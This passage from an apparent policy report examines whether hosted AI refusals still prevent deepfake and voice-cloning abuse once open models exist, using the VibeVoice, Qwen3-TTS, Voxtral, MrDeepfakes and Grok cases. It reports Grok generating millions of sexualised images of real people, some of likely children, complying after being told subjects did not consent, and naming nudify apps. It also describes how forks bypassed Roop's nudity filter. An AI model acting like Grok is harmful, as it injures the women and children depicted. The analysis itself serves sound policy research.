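Microsoft tried to withdraw the model within eleven days of its release, but it was too late. A later collection, *vibevoice-models*, still offers the larger version, listing the 4 September upload as its source and MIT as its licence. That licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the files, so the people who preserved the model didn't need Microsoft's permission.

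The collection's description also lists three protections from Microsoft: a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, an inaudible watermark, and request logs for detecting abuse. It describes all three as built into the weights, but this cannot be right for the logs, because a private copy sends Microsoft no record. Anyone with audio-editing software can cut the spoken notice. The watermark is harder to remove by hand and may be the only one of the three that still has any effect after the model is downloaded.

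Microsoft did not describe the misuse or its extent, so it could have been anything from a few crude celebrity imitations to organised fraud. The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration, but its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still lists the smaller model for download.

Microsoft had no way to ask people who downloaded VibeVoice for the recorded consent that its hosted service requires. In December 2025, apparently having learned from this, the company published a smaller real-time version with preset voices in a processed form, so users don't supply recordings. Microsoft (2025) said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start faster, and it asked anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team.

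That restriction does not seem to have deterred many people. Microsoft's Hugging Face collection shows about 649,000 downloads for the newer, preset-voice model and 35,000 for the older one. The newer model is also smaller and faster, which may explain most of the difference, but there is clearly strong demand for open speech models that cannot easily copy a new person's voice.

### Qwen3-TTS

In January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of Qwen3-TTS, a family of speech models that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not describe a consent check.

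The team compared four versions with two commercial systems, MiniMax-Speech and ElevenLabs Multilingual v2, in ten languages. It used two automatic measures. For *speaker similarity*, software converts each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice and calculates how closely the lists agree, with 1 as a perfect match. For *word error rate*, speech-recognition software transcribes the output, and the score is the percentage of words it gets wrong, so lower is better. These are some of the results for the larger of the two versions that the team labels "12Hz":

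| Language | Measure | Qwen3-TTS | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Similarity | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| English | Word errors | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| German | Similarity | 0.775 | 0.733 | 0.614 |
| German | Word errors | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Portuguese | Similarity | 0.817 | 0.805 | 0.711 |
| Portuguese | Word errors | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

This version had a higher similarity score than both commercial systems in all ten languages. The other three versions each scored lower than MiniMax in at least one. The word error results were more mixed, and this version had the lowest rate in five languages.

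The developer ran these tests on its own product. The ElevenLabs model in the tests was its strongest competitor only briefly, if ever, since Mistral was comparing its own system with ElevenLabs v3 two months later. A similarity score also does not show whether a person would be fooled. Still, Qwen3-TTS beat the ElevenLabs model by large margins, and the tests would have to be badly wrong for it to be useless for impersonation.

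An open model does not need to beat the best hosted one to be useful for fraud. A telephone line already degrades the sound, and a frightened parent isn't comparing two samples side by side. An open model good enough for fraud could therefore exist well before one good enough for an audiobook publisher. This is one reason the lag, which a later section measures, depends so much on the task.

Hu and colleagues also tested VibeVoice on long texts. Qwen3-TTS had a lower error rate than VibeVoice in English (1.2% against 1.8%) and in Chinese (1.5% against 22.6%). The Qwen version in this test had been adapted to a single voice, so the comparison measures how accurately the models read aloud, not how well they clone voices. But even if Microsoft had deleted every copy of VibeVoice, users would have had another capable open model within five months.

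### The part that Mistral left out

The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. Its announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), says the system can adapt to a new voice from as little as three seconds of audio and that a model "with several reference voices" is available as open weights. The downloadable model cannot clone voices the way the hosted one can.

Mistral published Voxtral TTS's main model and decoder without the encoder, which processes the recording of the voice to be cloned. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) explains that the encoder converts the recording into tokens, short codes that capture what the speaker said and how they sounded. The main model reads those tokens together with the text to be spoken and produces more tokens, which the decoder turns into sound. vLLM's *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, warns that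 supplying a recording produces an error because the encoder's weights are missing. Users can choose from 20 preset voices, and Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs anyone who wants another to the company's hosted studio.

Mistral has not said why. Safety is one possible motive, which Microsoft gave for a similar choice three months earlier. Revenue is another, because the omission sends customers who want their own voices to a paid service. The non-commercial licence also suggests a revenue motive, although Mistral says the model inherited that licence from the recordings behind the preset voices. Both motives could well have played a part. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) reports that developers on Reddit complained about the missing feature.

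Because of the omission, the public cannot download the version of Voxtral behind Mistral's best-known result. Listeners preferred that version to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of blind comparisons of cloned voices, but this does not show an open-weight model overtaking a hosted one. The fairer figure for the open release is the 58.3% that Voxtral achieved with preset voices.

Leaving out a component is harder to get around than adding a filter, because users have nothing to switch off. It may not be permanent, since the error message shows only that the normal route fails, and someone with enough skill could try to train a replacement encoder to work with the published decoder. But there is little reason to do so when Qwen3-TTS can already clone voices without any repair. Mistral's choice therefore prevents some abuse of its own model but probably little abuse overall, much like OpenAI's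 choice two years earlier.

### Which tools do abusers use?

Hosted services never stopped offering voice cloning to the public. xAI lets customers create a voice in its web console from a clip of up to 120 seconds, but only enterprise customers can create one through the API. Mistral invites people to record a voice in its studio. Websites like these are the easiest way for someone without technical skills to clone a voice, and whether they lead to abuse depends largely on how seriously the provider checks consent.

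A downloaded model takes a little more effort to use. Voxtral, with about four billion parameters, runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest Qwen3-TTS models have 1.7 billion parameters, so they should need less memory. The user leaves no account, payment record or uploaded sample with a provider. A careful criminal who plans hundreds of calls has good reason to accept the extra work, while a teenager who wants to imitate a teacher probably doesn't.

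There is too little information about actual abuse to test that expectation. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice. The Associated Press story in Fortune mentions the investigation but doesn't name the tool, so the case shows that cloned voices cause harm but not which company's checks could have prevented it. Microsoft's notice identifies a tool but not the harm done with it.

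Neither case supports an estimate of how much voice fraud begins on hosted services. An estimate would require fraud reports that record which product made each voice. Victims rarely know this, because they heard the voice over the phone, often have no recording, and cannot tell from the sound whether it came from a website or from a model on someone's own computer.

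## What did hosted restrictions achieve in face swapping?

Free face-swapping tools came before hosted ones. No company ever had a head start like the four months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, so anyone a hosted service refused could always use an open equivalent. Most attempts at control therefore targeted the sites that store the code, the cloud computers that run it, and the forums where people trade the results.

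### From thousands of photographs to one

An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available face-swapping program, according to *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022). In *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025), InsightFace, a face-analysis software project, dates the first celebrity videos to late 2017. Reporters found some of them on the video host Gfycat that December. Gfycat began removing them in January 2018, but Vice reported in *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* that several well-known examples stayed online.

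Other programmers copied the Reddit code to GitHub, a site for sharing software, and built on it. On MrDeepfakes, which became the largest open forum for sexual deepfakes, most makers used one of two free programs, DeepFaceLab or FaceSwap. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forum's guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target, from many angles and with many expressions. Makers had to clean and align the pictures, then train a model on that one face. In 2019 a member reported that a job which took a day on a home computer took an hour on a rented one.

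InsightFace's model inswapper_128 removed the need for users to train a model. It extracts a numerical description of a face from a single photograph, then redraws the face in the video to match while keeping the original expression, lighting and pose. Roop, a free program built on it, was circulating by summer 2023. Its description, preserved in a copy of *Roop*, included the phrase "No dataset, no training", although installing it still took technical skill. According to hacksider's *roop-cam Discussions*, a webcam version existed by 22 May 2024, when its owner archived the project. More recently, *FaceFusion Mobile model sets* describes face-swapping models that run on a phone's own AI processor.

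| Date | Tool | What users could now do without |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | The Reddit program and its successors | Editing the video by hand |
| By summer 2023 | Roop | A large photo collection and training |
| By May 2024 | roop-cam | A finished recording |
| Later | FaceFusion Mobile | A computer |

The single-photo tools were easier to use but didn't always give better results. Forum members praised them for simple videos but complained that they handled complicated ones poorly, especially when something covered part of the face or the person turned sideways.

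### Filters and forks

Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven members of an open-source face-swapping project that opposed sexual deepfakes. Its leaders had discussed a filter for pornographic content, but many members saw no point in one, because anyone could delete it from the code. One leader thought a filter would do harm, because users would switch to a *fork*, an independently developed copy, and leave behind the project's ethical rules and moderators.

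The project instead refused to help anyone making sexual material and banned people who even discussed it. People could get that help on the MrDeepfakes forum. Its members preferred DeepFaceLab partly because its developer did not object to sexual uses, whereas FaceSwap's team would not discuss them. About 81% of technical questions on the forum got a reply, and the median wait was 3.4 hours. Refusing support may have put off some beginners, but those who found the forum could usually get help.

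Roop had a built-in check against nudity, but Han and colleagues found links on MrDeepfakes to nine forks of Roop, seven of which bypassed it. This bears out the leader's worry about forks. A pornography forum attracts links to unfiltered versions, so the share of all forks that bypass the check is probably lower. Roop's developer ended the project after a collaborator put a "problematic video" in its documentation in mid-2023, where it went unnoticed for two weeks. The developer told readers that the software still worked. The webcam version descended from a fork called "nsfw-roop". Ecosyste.ms lists about 6,900 forks. Most are probably idle copies, but each one preserves the code.

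InsightFace came closer to a hosted restriction. It published its 128-pixel model but withheld sharper ones, a decision FaceFusion's *FAQ* attributes to ethical reasons. In *innswap*, Dullson, who uploaded a surviving copy of the old model, complained that people could reach the newer version only through a bot on the chat service Discord. InsightFace sells access to "high-fidelity" models, so it also had a commercial reason to withhold them, much as Mistral did with its voice encoder.

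FaceFusion is another free face-swapping program. Its developers first worked around the low resolution with a feature called pixel boost. They later published *models-3.3.0*, a collection that includes models labelled "256", apparently twice the earlier resolution in each direction. InsightFace's restriction seems to have delayed sharper open swaps without preventing them, though it is unclear how long the delay lasted. The developers of this open equivalent also had ethical concerns, since FaceFusion blocks sexual content.

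Withdrawing the older model worked even less well. Hugging Face disabled one copy at the original author's request, noting that the model had no licence allowing redistribution (*Access to this model has been disabled*). The lack of such a licence gave InsightFace a stronger legal position than Microsoft had with VibeVoice, whose licence let anyone share it. Yet Dullson's copy is on Hugging Face, labelled with a permissive licence that contradicts its description.

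### What people paid for on MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Han and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, crawled its public pages in October and November 2023. They collected video descriptions, user profiles and forum threads, but no images or videos. They also closely read a random sample of 263 of the 830 paid requests and studied 25 guides and tutorials.

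The site listed 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, and its tags named 3,803 individuals. Of the most frequently depicted people, 95% were women. The rules allowed only celebrities, but 14% of those people fell far short of the site's thresholds for fame. Two users had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes 2023 as the site's peak and compares its catalogue with Grok's output. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The totals are not directly comparable, because a picture of someone in a bikini is very different from a pornographic video. Still, they suggest that an unrestricted hosted tool can add a lot of sexualised material, even years after free alternatives appeared.

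Production on MrDeepfakes depended on a small number of people. Of the 1,880 users who had uploaded videos, 657 had uploaded more than 95% of the videos. Almost 95% of paid requests received a public reply, typically within 16 hours, and one seller had answered 531 requests.

Only 58 posts mentioned a price that a buyer or seller would accept. These prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. The highest was a moderator's estimate for a scene that seemed to need a professional effects artist instead of AI. Moderators also warned buyers that anything under about $50 would be poor. Some moderators sold videos themselves, so they had a financial interest in giving this advice, but the demand for paid work suggests that good results still took skill in late 2023, months after Roop appeared. Half of the threads in the sections on making sexual videos were about technical problems. Only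 8% of requests for other members to assemble a new set of face pictures led to a link to a file.

These findings describe people who wanted convincing videos, often of actresses and singers. Someone who uses a one-photo program to humiliate a classmate has no reason to hire anyone, so they would not appear in the marketplace. The skill barrier therefore protected people mainly against high-quality fakes, and buyers could get around it by paying someone who had the skill. One buyer asked for a video of someone described as their partner and reported receiving it within a week, after sending "just a few photos".

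### After the site closed

On 5 May 2025, a notice on the MrDeepfakes homepage said that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site would not return (NHPR, *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). 404 Media could not establish which provider it was or why it had acted (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has confirmed one.

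Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tried to measure what happened next on 4chan and two forums that they do not name. They compared each forum's deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of its other pornography sections that had followed a similar path before the House vote. The mix gives an estimate of how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the vote and the closure. The gaps over the following 23 weeks were:

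| Section | Average weekly posts above or below the estimate | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Weakly |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No |

The 4chan section is a general board for adult requests, but 86% of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers sampled asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals. The 4chan result is weak because the method could compare the section with only nine others, and the site had been offline for eleven days shortly before the vote.

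Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved to other platforms. The evidence that there was no general decline is fairly convincing, but the evidence for migration is much weaker. They didn't follow individual users from one site to another. Activity on Website A began to climb in mid-March, weeks before the vote, perhaps because users anticipated it or because British online-safety rules were coming into force. Better image generators could also have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting posting of ordinary pornography, and that growth would appear in the comparison as an effect of the closure.

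The increase also looks too large to come only from users who moved from MrDeepfakes. Between 2018 and late 2023, that site gained an average of just under 300 publicly visible videos and forum posts a week. Its growth had accelerated since 2021, but the three other forums together gained more than 4,000 posts a week above the estimates. Former MrDeepfakes users would have had to post far more than before to account for most of that.

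The number of videos posted also doesn't measure how much people watch them. The closure took down a catalogue with 1.5 billion views, and nobody has shown how much of that audience found the same videos elsewhere. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counts the closure as progress against distribution but notes that nudify services kept the images as easy to make as ever.

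Some of the paid work may have moved to ordinary freelance sites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, of which 83% included features that enable deepfakes. About three-quarters of the sellers joined in 2025, which could reflect a migration from MrDeepfakes or a young market that was growing anyway.

### Controls outside the model

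Withdrawal of hosting is the only one of these controls whose effects have been measured, and the measurement cannot separate them from the effects of the new law. The largest site closed because it lost one provider, but activity across the three forums did not fall. In June 2026 the US government went further and seized the domains of two sites, CFake.com and SOCFake.com, under the Take It Down Act, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end in September 2025, so they cannot show whether seizures work better than a provider's withdrawal.

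Restricting access to computing power hindered some deepfake makers but not all. In May 2022 Google banned deepfake training on Colab, a service that lends people powerful processors, partly for free. Within about a month, members of the MrDeepfakes forum reported interrupted sessions and began to share workarounds, one of which supposedly took half an hour and no knowledge of programming. Two years later, some members could still use Colab, while others got errors. Han and colleagues judge that such bans significantly raise the cost of making deepfakes and may turn away less capable users. This is plausible, but the evidence is forum posts rather than a count of videos before and after the ban. The ban has since become less important because the single-photo tools need no training.

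GitHub had a harder decision, because some of the software has legitimate uses. Vice found that an advertisement for the Belgian football association had been made with DeepFaceLab. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub said it would distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate uses. It disabled DeepFaceLab's page in August 2024 for breaking its terms. Forum members had already linked to 13 forks, so the most likely effect was to make the program harder for newcomers to find and update.

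Payment companies had some leverage over part of the MrDeepfakes community. The site sold its own tokens through a cryptocurrency processor, so card companies could not block those sales. But 35% of video descriptions contained outside links, and about half of those links led to payment or subscription sites, including PayPal and Patreon. Those companies could have cut off part of the video makers' income, but could have done little about the third of video requests that offered no money, or about 4chan, where people fulfil requests for free. Payment pressure had a clearer effect on Civitai, which depended on card payments and had a legitimate business to protect.

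Search engines were an important route to MrDeepfakes, which was the top result for celebrity sexual deepfakes when Han and colleagues decided to name it. Demoting the site might have reduced casual visits, but the best guide to how much is still research on film piracy. There is even less evidence for app stores. 404 Media has described Apple's "dual use" problem with face-swapping apps, which is that people can use the same app to make a joke or to attack someone's dignity, but this doesn't show how well any remedy works.

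Criminal law might deter the skilled makers the paid market depended on. In February 2024 a MrDeepfakes staff member wrote that a federal ban would be a reason to quit "without feeling bad". Deterrence is less likely where users are anonymous and the operator ignores the law. Website A had no formal way to request removal, and its technical records pointed to Belize. On 4chan, posts disappear within days, often before anyone can process a complaint, and by then other users may have saved the pictures.

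## Do hosted refusals still prevent harm once an open equivalent exists?

One argument that hosted refusals no longer prevent harm is that people already make many abusive images and videos with open-weight models. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people in 41 days of posts from 4chan's adult requests board in early 2026. Using a commercial detector, they attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. Anyone can download models from these families, so refusals by OpenAI or Google might not have stopped the people who made this material.

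Makers also now need only one photograph to digitally undress someone or animate them in a sexual video, which helps explain why 56% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities. People who can't run a model can ask someone who can, and the most prolific maker on the board supplied 780 items. Deleting the tools from their original host does little to stop people from getting them. Nearly all the sexual fine-tuned variants that users shared came through a single archive site, where people could still download models even though 63% of them had disappeared from their original host at least once.

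Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro draw a parallel with online sex advertising. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking, and two large sites for sex ads shut down two weeks later. Within months there were significantly more of these ads, and more people were visiting offshore sites. But advertisers whose income is at stake have strong reasons to find another site, so their behavior is a poor guide to how someone with a passing wish to see a colleague undressed would respond to a refusal.

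If almost all blocked users go elsewhere (displacement close to 100%), a hosted refusal prevents almost nothing. The total amount of abuse should then hardly change when a provider stops refusing, because everyone who wanted to make abusive images already could. xAI unintentionally tested this prediction at the end of 2025.

### Grok, before and after 31 December 2025

By December, Stable Diffusion had been free to download for more than three years. On the social network X, users could reply to anyone's photograph, tag xAI's chatbot Grok and ask it to alter the picture. Grok posted the result publicly in the same thread. Requests to undress people increased through the month, and on the 31st Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

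Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count the images Grok posted. It posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. These totals include harmless pictures, and there is no matching estimate of the sexualised share for the earlier period.

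*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, examined 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. 53% of them showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Simple requests were enough to get these images. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

About 8,500 accounts had requested the 20,000 Grok images, an average of fewer than three each. Because the images are a sample, this understates how many each account requested in total, but the requests still seem spread across far more people than the uploads to MrDeepfakes, where a few hundred people had posted nearly all the videos.

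The researcher Genevieve Oh compared Grok with dedicated sites and found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that the other leading sites averaged 79 an hour combined. However, a count of public posts leaves out images that services deliver privately to their customers.

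### Why one estimate is 41% and the other 65%

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women and another to classify sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women. At that rate, 4.4 million images would include at least 1.8 million such images.

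The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from an eleven-day period beginning on 29 December. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about three million across the period. The count included images of men and children, and the definition of sexualised covered sexual positions, sexual fluids, and anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

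The random sample's sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, so the gap must come mainly from what each group counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. If the same proportion held in the Center's sample, leaving out men and boys would lower its 65% to about 53%, closing half the gap. The broader definition, the slightly different dates and the newspaper's deliberate caution could account for the rest.

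The Center's estimate for children is less precise because it found only 101 sexualised images of likely children in the sample. Scaled up, that gives about 23,000 images, but from sampling error alone the true figure could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The AI tool's mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty.

### What followed each restriction

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying users. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users, who pay for their status, accounted for 22% of the images before the change. Afterwards they accounted for virtually all of them. If the paying users had kept requesting images at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to continue, the number of images would have dropped by 78%. Conger and colleagues report a significant reduction but give no figure.

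A modest fee seems to have deterred many users of Grok's public account. Some may have moved to X's desktop site or the separate Grok app, where TechSpot noted that people could still edit pictures without a subscription. These other parts of Grok were the nearest substitutes for the public account, and using them took less effort than installing Stable Diffusion.

The second restriction was on content. On 14 or 15 January, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block on altered photographs applied worldwide, while the block on newly generated images applied only where such images were illegal. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The drop came slightly before the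 announcement, so xAI had probably already begun filtering, though the fee may also have changed who was requesting images.

Grok's public account then mostly ignored requests for bikini images, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its app and website still made sexual images in private. In tests for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters found that Grok sometimes complied even after they warned it that the subject did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts at first and 29 of 43 in a later round, according to Particle.news' summary of the tests, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

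The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok's public account to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were posted between late December and 11 January. Users still made about 33,000 of these requests in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok no longer seemed to comply. Those who stopped asking had lost interest, given up, or gone somewhere else.

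Some users appear to have looked for another tool. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a study for Graphika, Patane (2026) found X users asking Grok which app was best at undressing people. Grok named and linked to nudify services. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted a tool or were advertising one. Comparing nudify-site traffic before and after 8 January would help, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue gives only an average for December to March.

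### Other explanations for the surge

It would be wrong to credit the filter with the whole decline in requests after Grok's surge, because several things changed at once. Musk, who owns the platform, had publicized Grok in a post. News coverage in the Institute's sample then rose from 3,307 posts on synthetic intimate images in December to 18,510 in January. Some people probably joined in because of the attention, and interest would have faded somewhat even without a restriction.

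Grok also distributed the pictures it made. When a user asked it to undress a woman, it posted the result in a thread where she and her followers could see it. The Institute found that many requesters wanted to humiliate the target in public. A model on a home computer doesn't give them an audience, so Stable Diffusion was never a full equivalent of Grok for those users. Their behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of a filter on a private image generator.

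The number of non-consensual images is uncertain too. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts. The Center's estimate therefore includes any images that users made from text alone. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies tagging Grok came from someone other than the original poster. That suggests consent was rare, but many of those replies only asked Grok a question. At least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for an image.

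Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many such images people were already making in private. The ten most popular nudify sites received 161 million visits from December to February, or about 1.8 million a day. At its peak, Grok produced roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Some of its users may have been customers of those sites trying a free alternative, in which case some of their Grok images replaced ones they would have made anyway.

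Even with these reservations, it is hard to believe that almost everyone who asked Grok for a sexualised picture would otherwise have made one with another tool that week. Many of them had probably never taken the trouble. OpenAI, Google and Meta had large audiences at the same time, and their users had access to the same open models, but there was no comparable surge of such images from their products. Those companies' refusals probably prevented a substantial number of images, though we can't tell from the Grok episode what share of blocked users would have gone elsewhere.

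### Offenders who avoid hosted tools

By contrast, people who make child sexual abuse material on the dark web still prefer open models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), because these models run locally, accept any prompt and lack meaningful moderation or detection. Offenders also trade training data and add-ons. One forum that the charity's analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, including some that reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims.

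The analysts also saw offenders advise one another against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums banned users who tried to use them for this purpose. The offenders feared surveillance, stored data and anything else that could link their activity to them. The provider's records deter them more than its refusals do, so even a hosted model that complied with every request would hold little appeal.

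A refusal on a hosted service therefore prevents very little of what these offenders make. Logging still matters because it deters them from using the newest hosted models, which are more capable than the open ones. This evidence comes from analysts' observations of specific communities, without counts, and one forum's ban suggests that at least some members had been tempted to use hosted models.

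Other people do take the risk. Grok generated an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children that appeared in public, on accounts that X could identify, so the people who requested them can't have been as cautious as the dark-web forum users. A provider that dropped its filter because "offenders use open models anyway" would be assuming that all offenders are as careful as the most careful ones.

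### Casual and determined users

The effect of a refusal depends on how much the user wants the image. Casual users here are those who give up because the image isn't worth an evening of installing software to them. Determined users want it enough to make the extra effort of using another tool, so the refusal only diverts them.

Perceived risk is part of the friction, and it can push people toward either hosted or downloaded models. The dark-web offenders think a hosted service is more dangerous than a downloaded model, whereas a teenager may worry more about installing strange software from a forum. The same person can also be casual about one request and determined about another. One 4chan user in the Institute's sample wanted a fake nude of a woman to "leak" to her group chat while she was unstable. Someone with that motive is likely to keep looking for a tool after one refusal.

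Overall displacement is an average across the two groups, weighted by how many blocked attempts each group makes:

*d* = *c* × *d*(casual) + (1 − *c*) × *d*(determined)

Here *c* is the share of blocked attempts that come from casual users. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 attempts and 90% of the determined users' attempts move elsewhere. These numbers and the others in the table are invented, but they show how much the mix of casual and determined users matters.

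| Blocked attempts | Casual attempts that move | Total that move | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 casual, 200 determined | 10% | 260 | 740 |
| 200 casual, 800 determined | 10% | 740 | 260 |
| 800 casual, 200 determined, with an easy substitute | 60% | 660 | 340 |

The first two rows have the same filter and open models, but the filter prevents almost three times as much harm when most users are casual. A mass-market app is probably closer to the first row, and a dark-web forum has even fewer casual users than the second. Grok's surge is therefore consistent with the Internet Watch Foundation's observations.

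Activity on the 4chan board supports the idea that having to run a model still deters people. Users can download the tools for free, and some threads link to step-by-step guides that require no background in machine learning, yet many people post a photograph and wait for a stranger to do the work. Requests about non-celebrities outnumber requests about celebrities nearly three to one. Hardware is one obstacle, since a common image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and a version of Wan needs 24. But some requesters may enjoy the interaction, because users treat successful makers as "wizards" and the requests are themselves a form of humiliation.

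The Institute found that links on X mostly led to commercial nudify sites, while 4chan and Telegram users more often ended up at guides and open-source software. It concludes that these links direct users to options that suit their technical ability and willingness to pay.

### Nudify services remove the friction

The third row of the table describes what nudify services do. Their operators typically run an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux on a server, so customers get a hosted product that doesn't refuse and takes no more skill to use than Grok did.

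In March 2026 the Institute identified 181 websites that let people upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexualised version. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December to March, and the largest had over nine million. These figures overstate the number of abusers because someone who visits three sites counts three times, many visitors presumably leave without making anything, and the list includes general image editors and face-swap tools that merely lack safeguards. Graphika's 2023 count covered far fewer providers, so comparing the two totals doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

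The services are cheap to try. Most offer one to five free pictures, then charge $0.10 to $0.50 per picture or $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription. Commissioned videos on MrDeepfakes had cost far more on average. Age checks are almost no obstacle. Of the 163 sites accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, two verified that a visitor was an adult, 61 asked the visitor to click "yes", and 100 did neither. British law had required robust checks on pornographic sites since July 2025.

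There is no good estimate of the industry's revenue. One prominent service claims that its affiliates, who earn commission by sending it customers, have made $2.6 million. Patane could not verify this. The Institute reports what appears to be the same claim and puts the commission at up to 40% of sales. If both figures are true, affiliates brought that one business at least $6.5 million in sales, not counting customers who came directly.

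Part of that money goes into making the services easier to find. A network of about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one nudify service between April 2025 and February 2026. The ten accounts Patane checked closely attracted almost no engagement. Other promoters planted PDFs full of search terms on university and government websites so that the PDFs would rank highly in search results. Patane also identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran vaguely worded advertisements to get past Meta's moderators.

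Most nudify sites depend on mainstream suppliers, which gives companies other than AI developers a chance to add friction. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* includes these findings for the 181 sites:

| Supplier | What it provides | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Content delivery and protection from attacks | 104 |
| Google | Tag Manager, a tool for managing tracking code | 93 |
| Namecheap | Domain registration | 65 |
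| Vercel | Website hosting | 28 |

The Institute found nothing to suggest that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had found a similar pattern in an earlier sample of 85 nudify sites. Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of them, and visitors could log in to 53 with a Google account. The sites are also less independent than they look. The Institute examined 28 nudify sites closely and used shared icons, addresses and contact details to identify at least 12 groups of domains, each with a common operator.

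Payments are harder to cut off. Some sites display a card checkout but send the money through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it difficult for card companies to recognise the merchant. Others accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's currency, which people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site with over a million monthly visitors recruits people to collect payments through their personal Venmo or Revolut accounts.

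If search engines demoted these sites, some casual users might not find a substitute after a hosted model refuses them. About a quarter of visits to the ten most popular sites came from ordinary search results, and another 16% from links on other websites. More than half were direct, typically from people who already knew the address, and demotion would barely affect them.

App stores have already tried something similar. In March 2026 the Institute easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores by searching for common terms. By June the same searches no longer returned them. The Institute did not measure whether people used the services less as a result, and it warns that operators of nudify websites can quickly move to new suppliers.

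## How long does it take for an open equivalent to appear?

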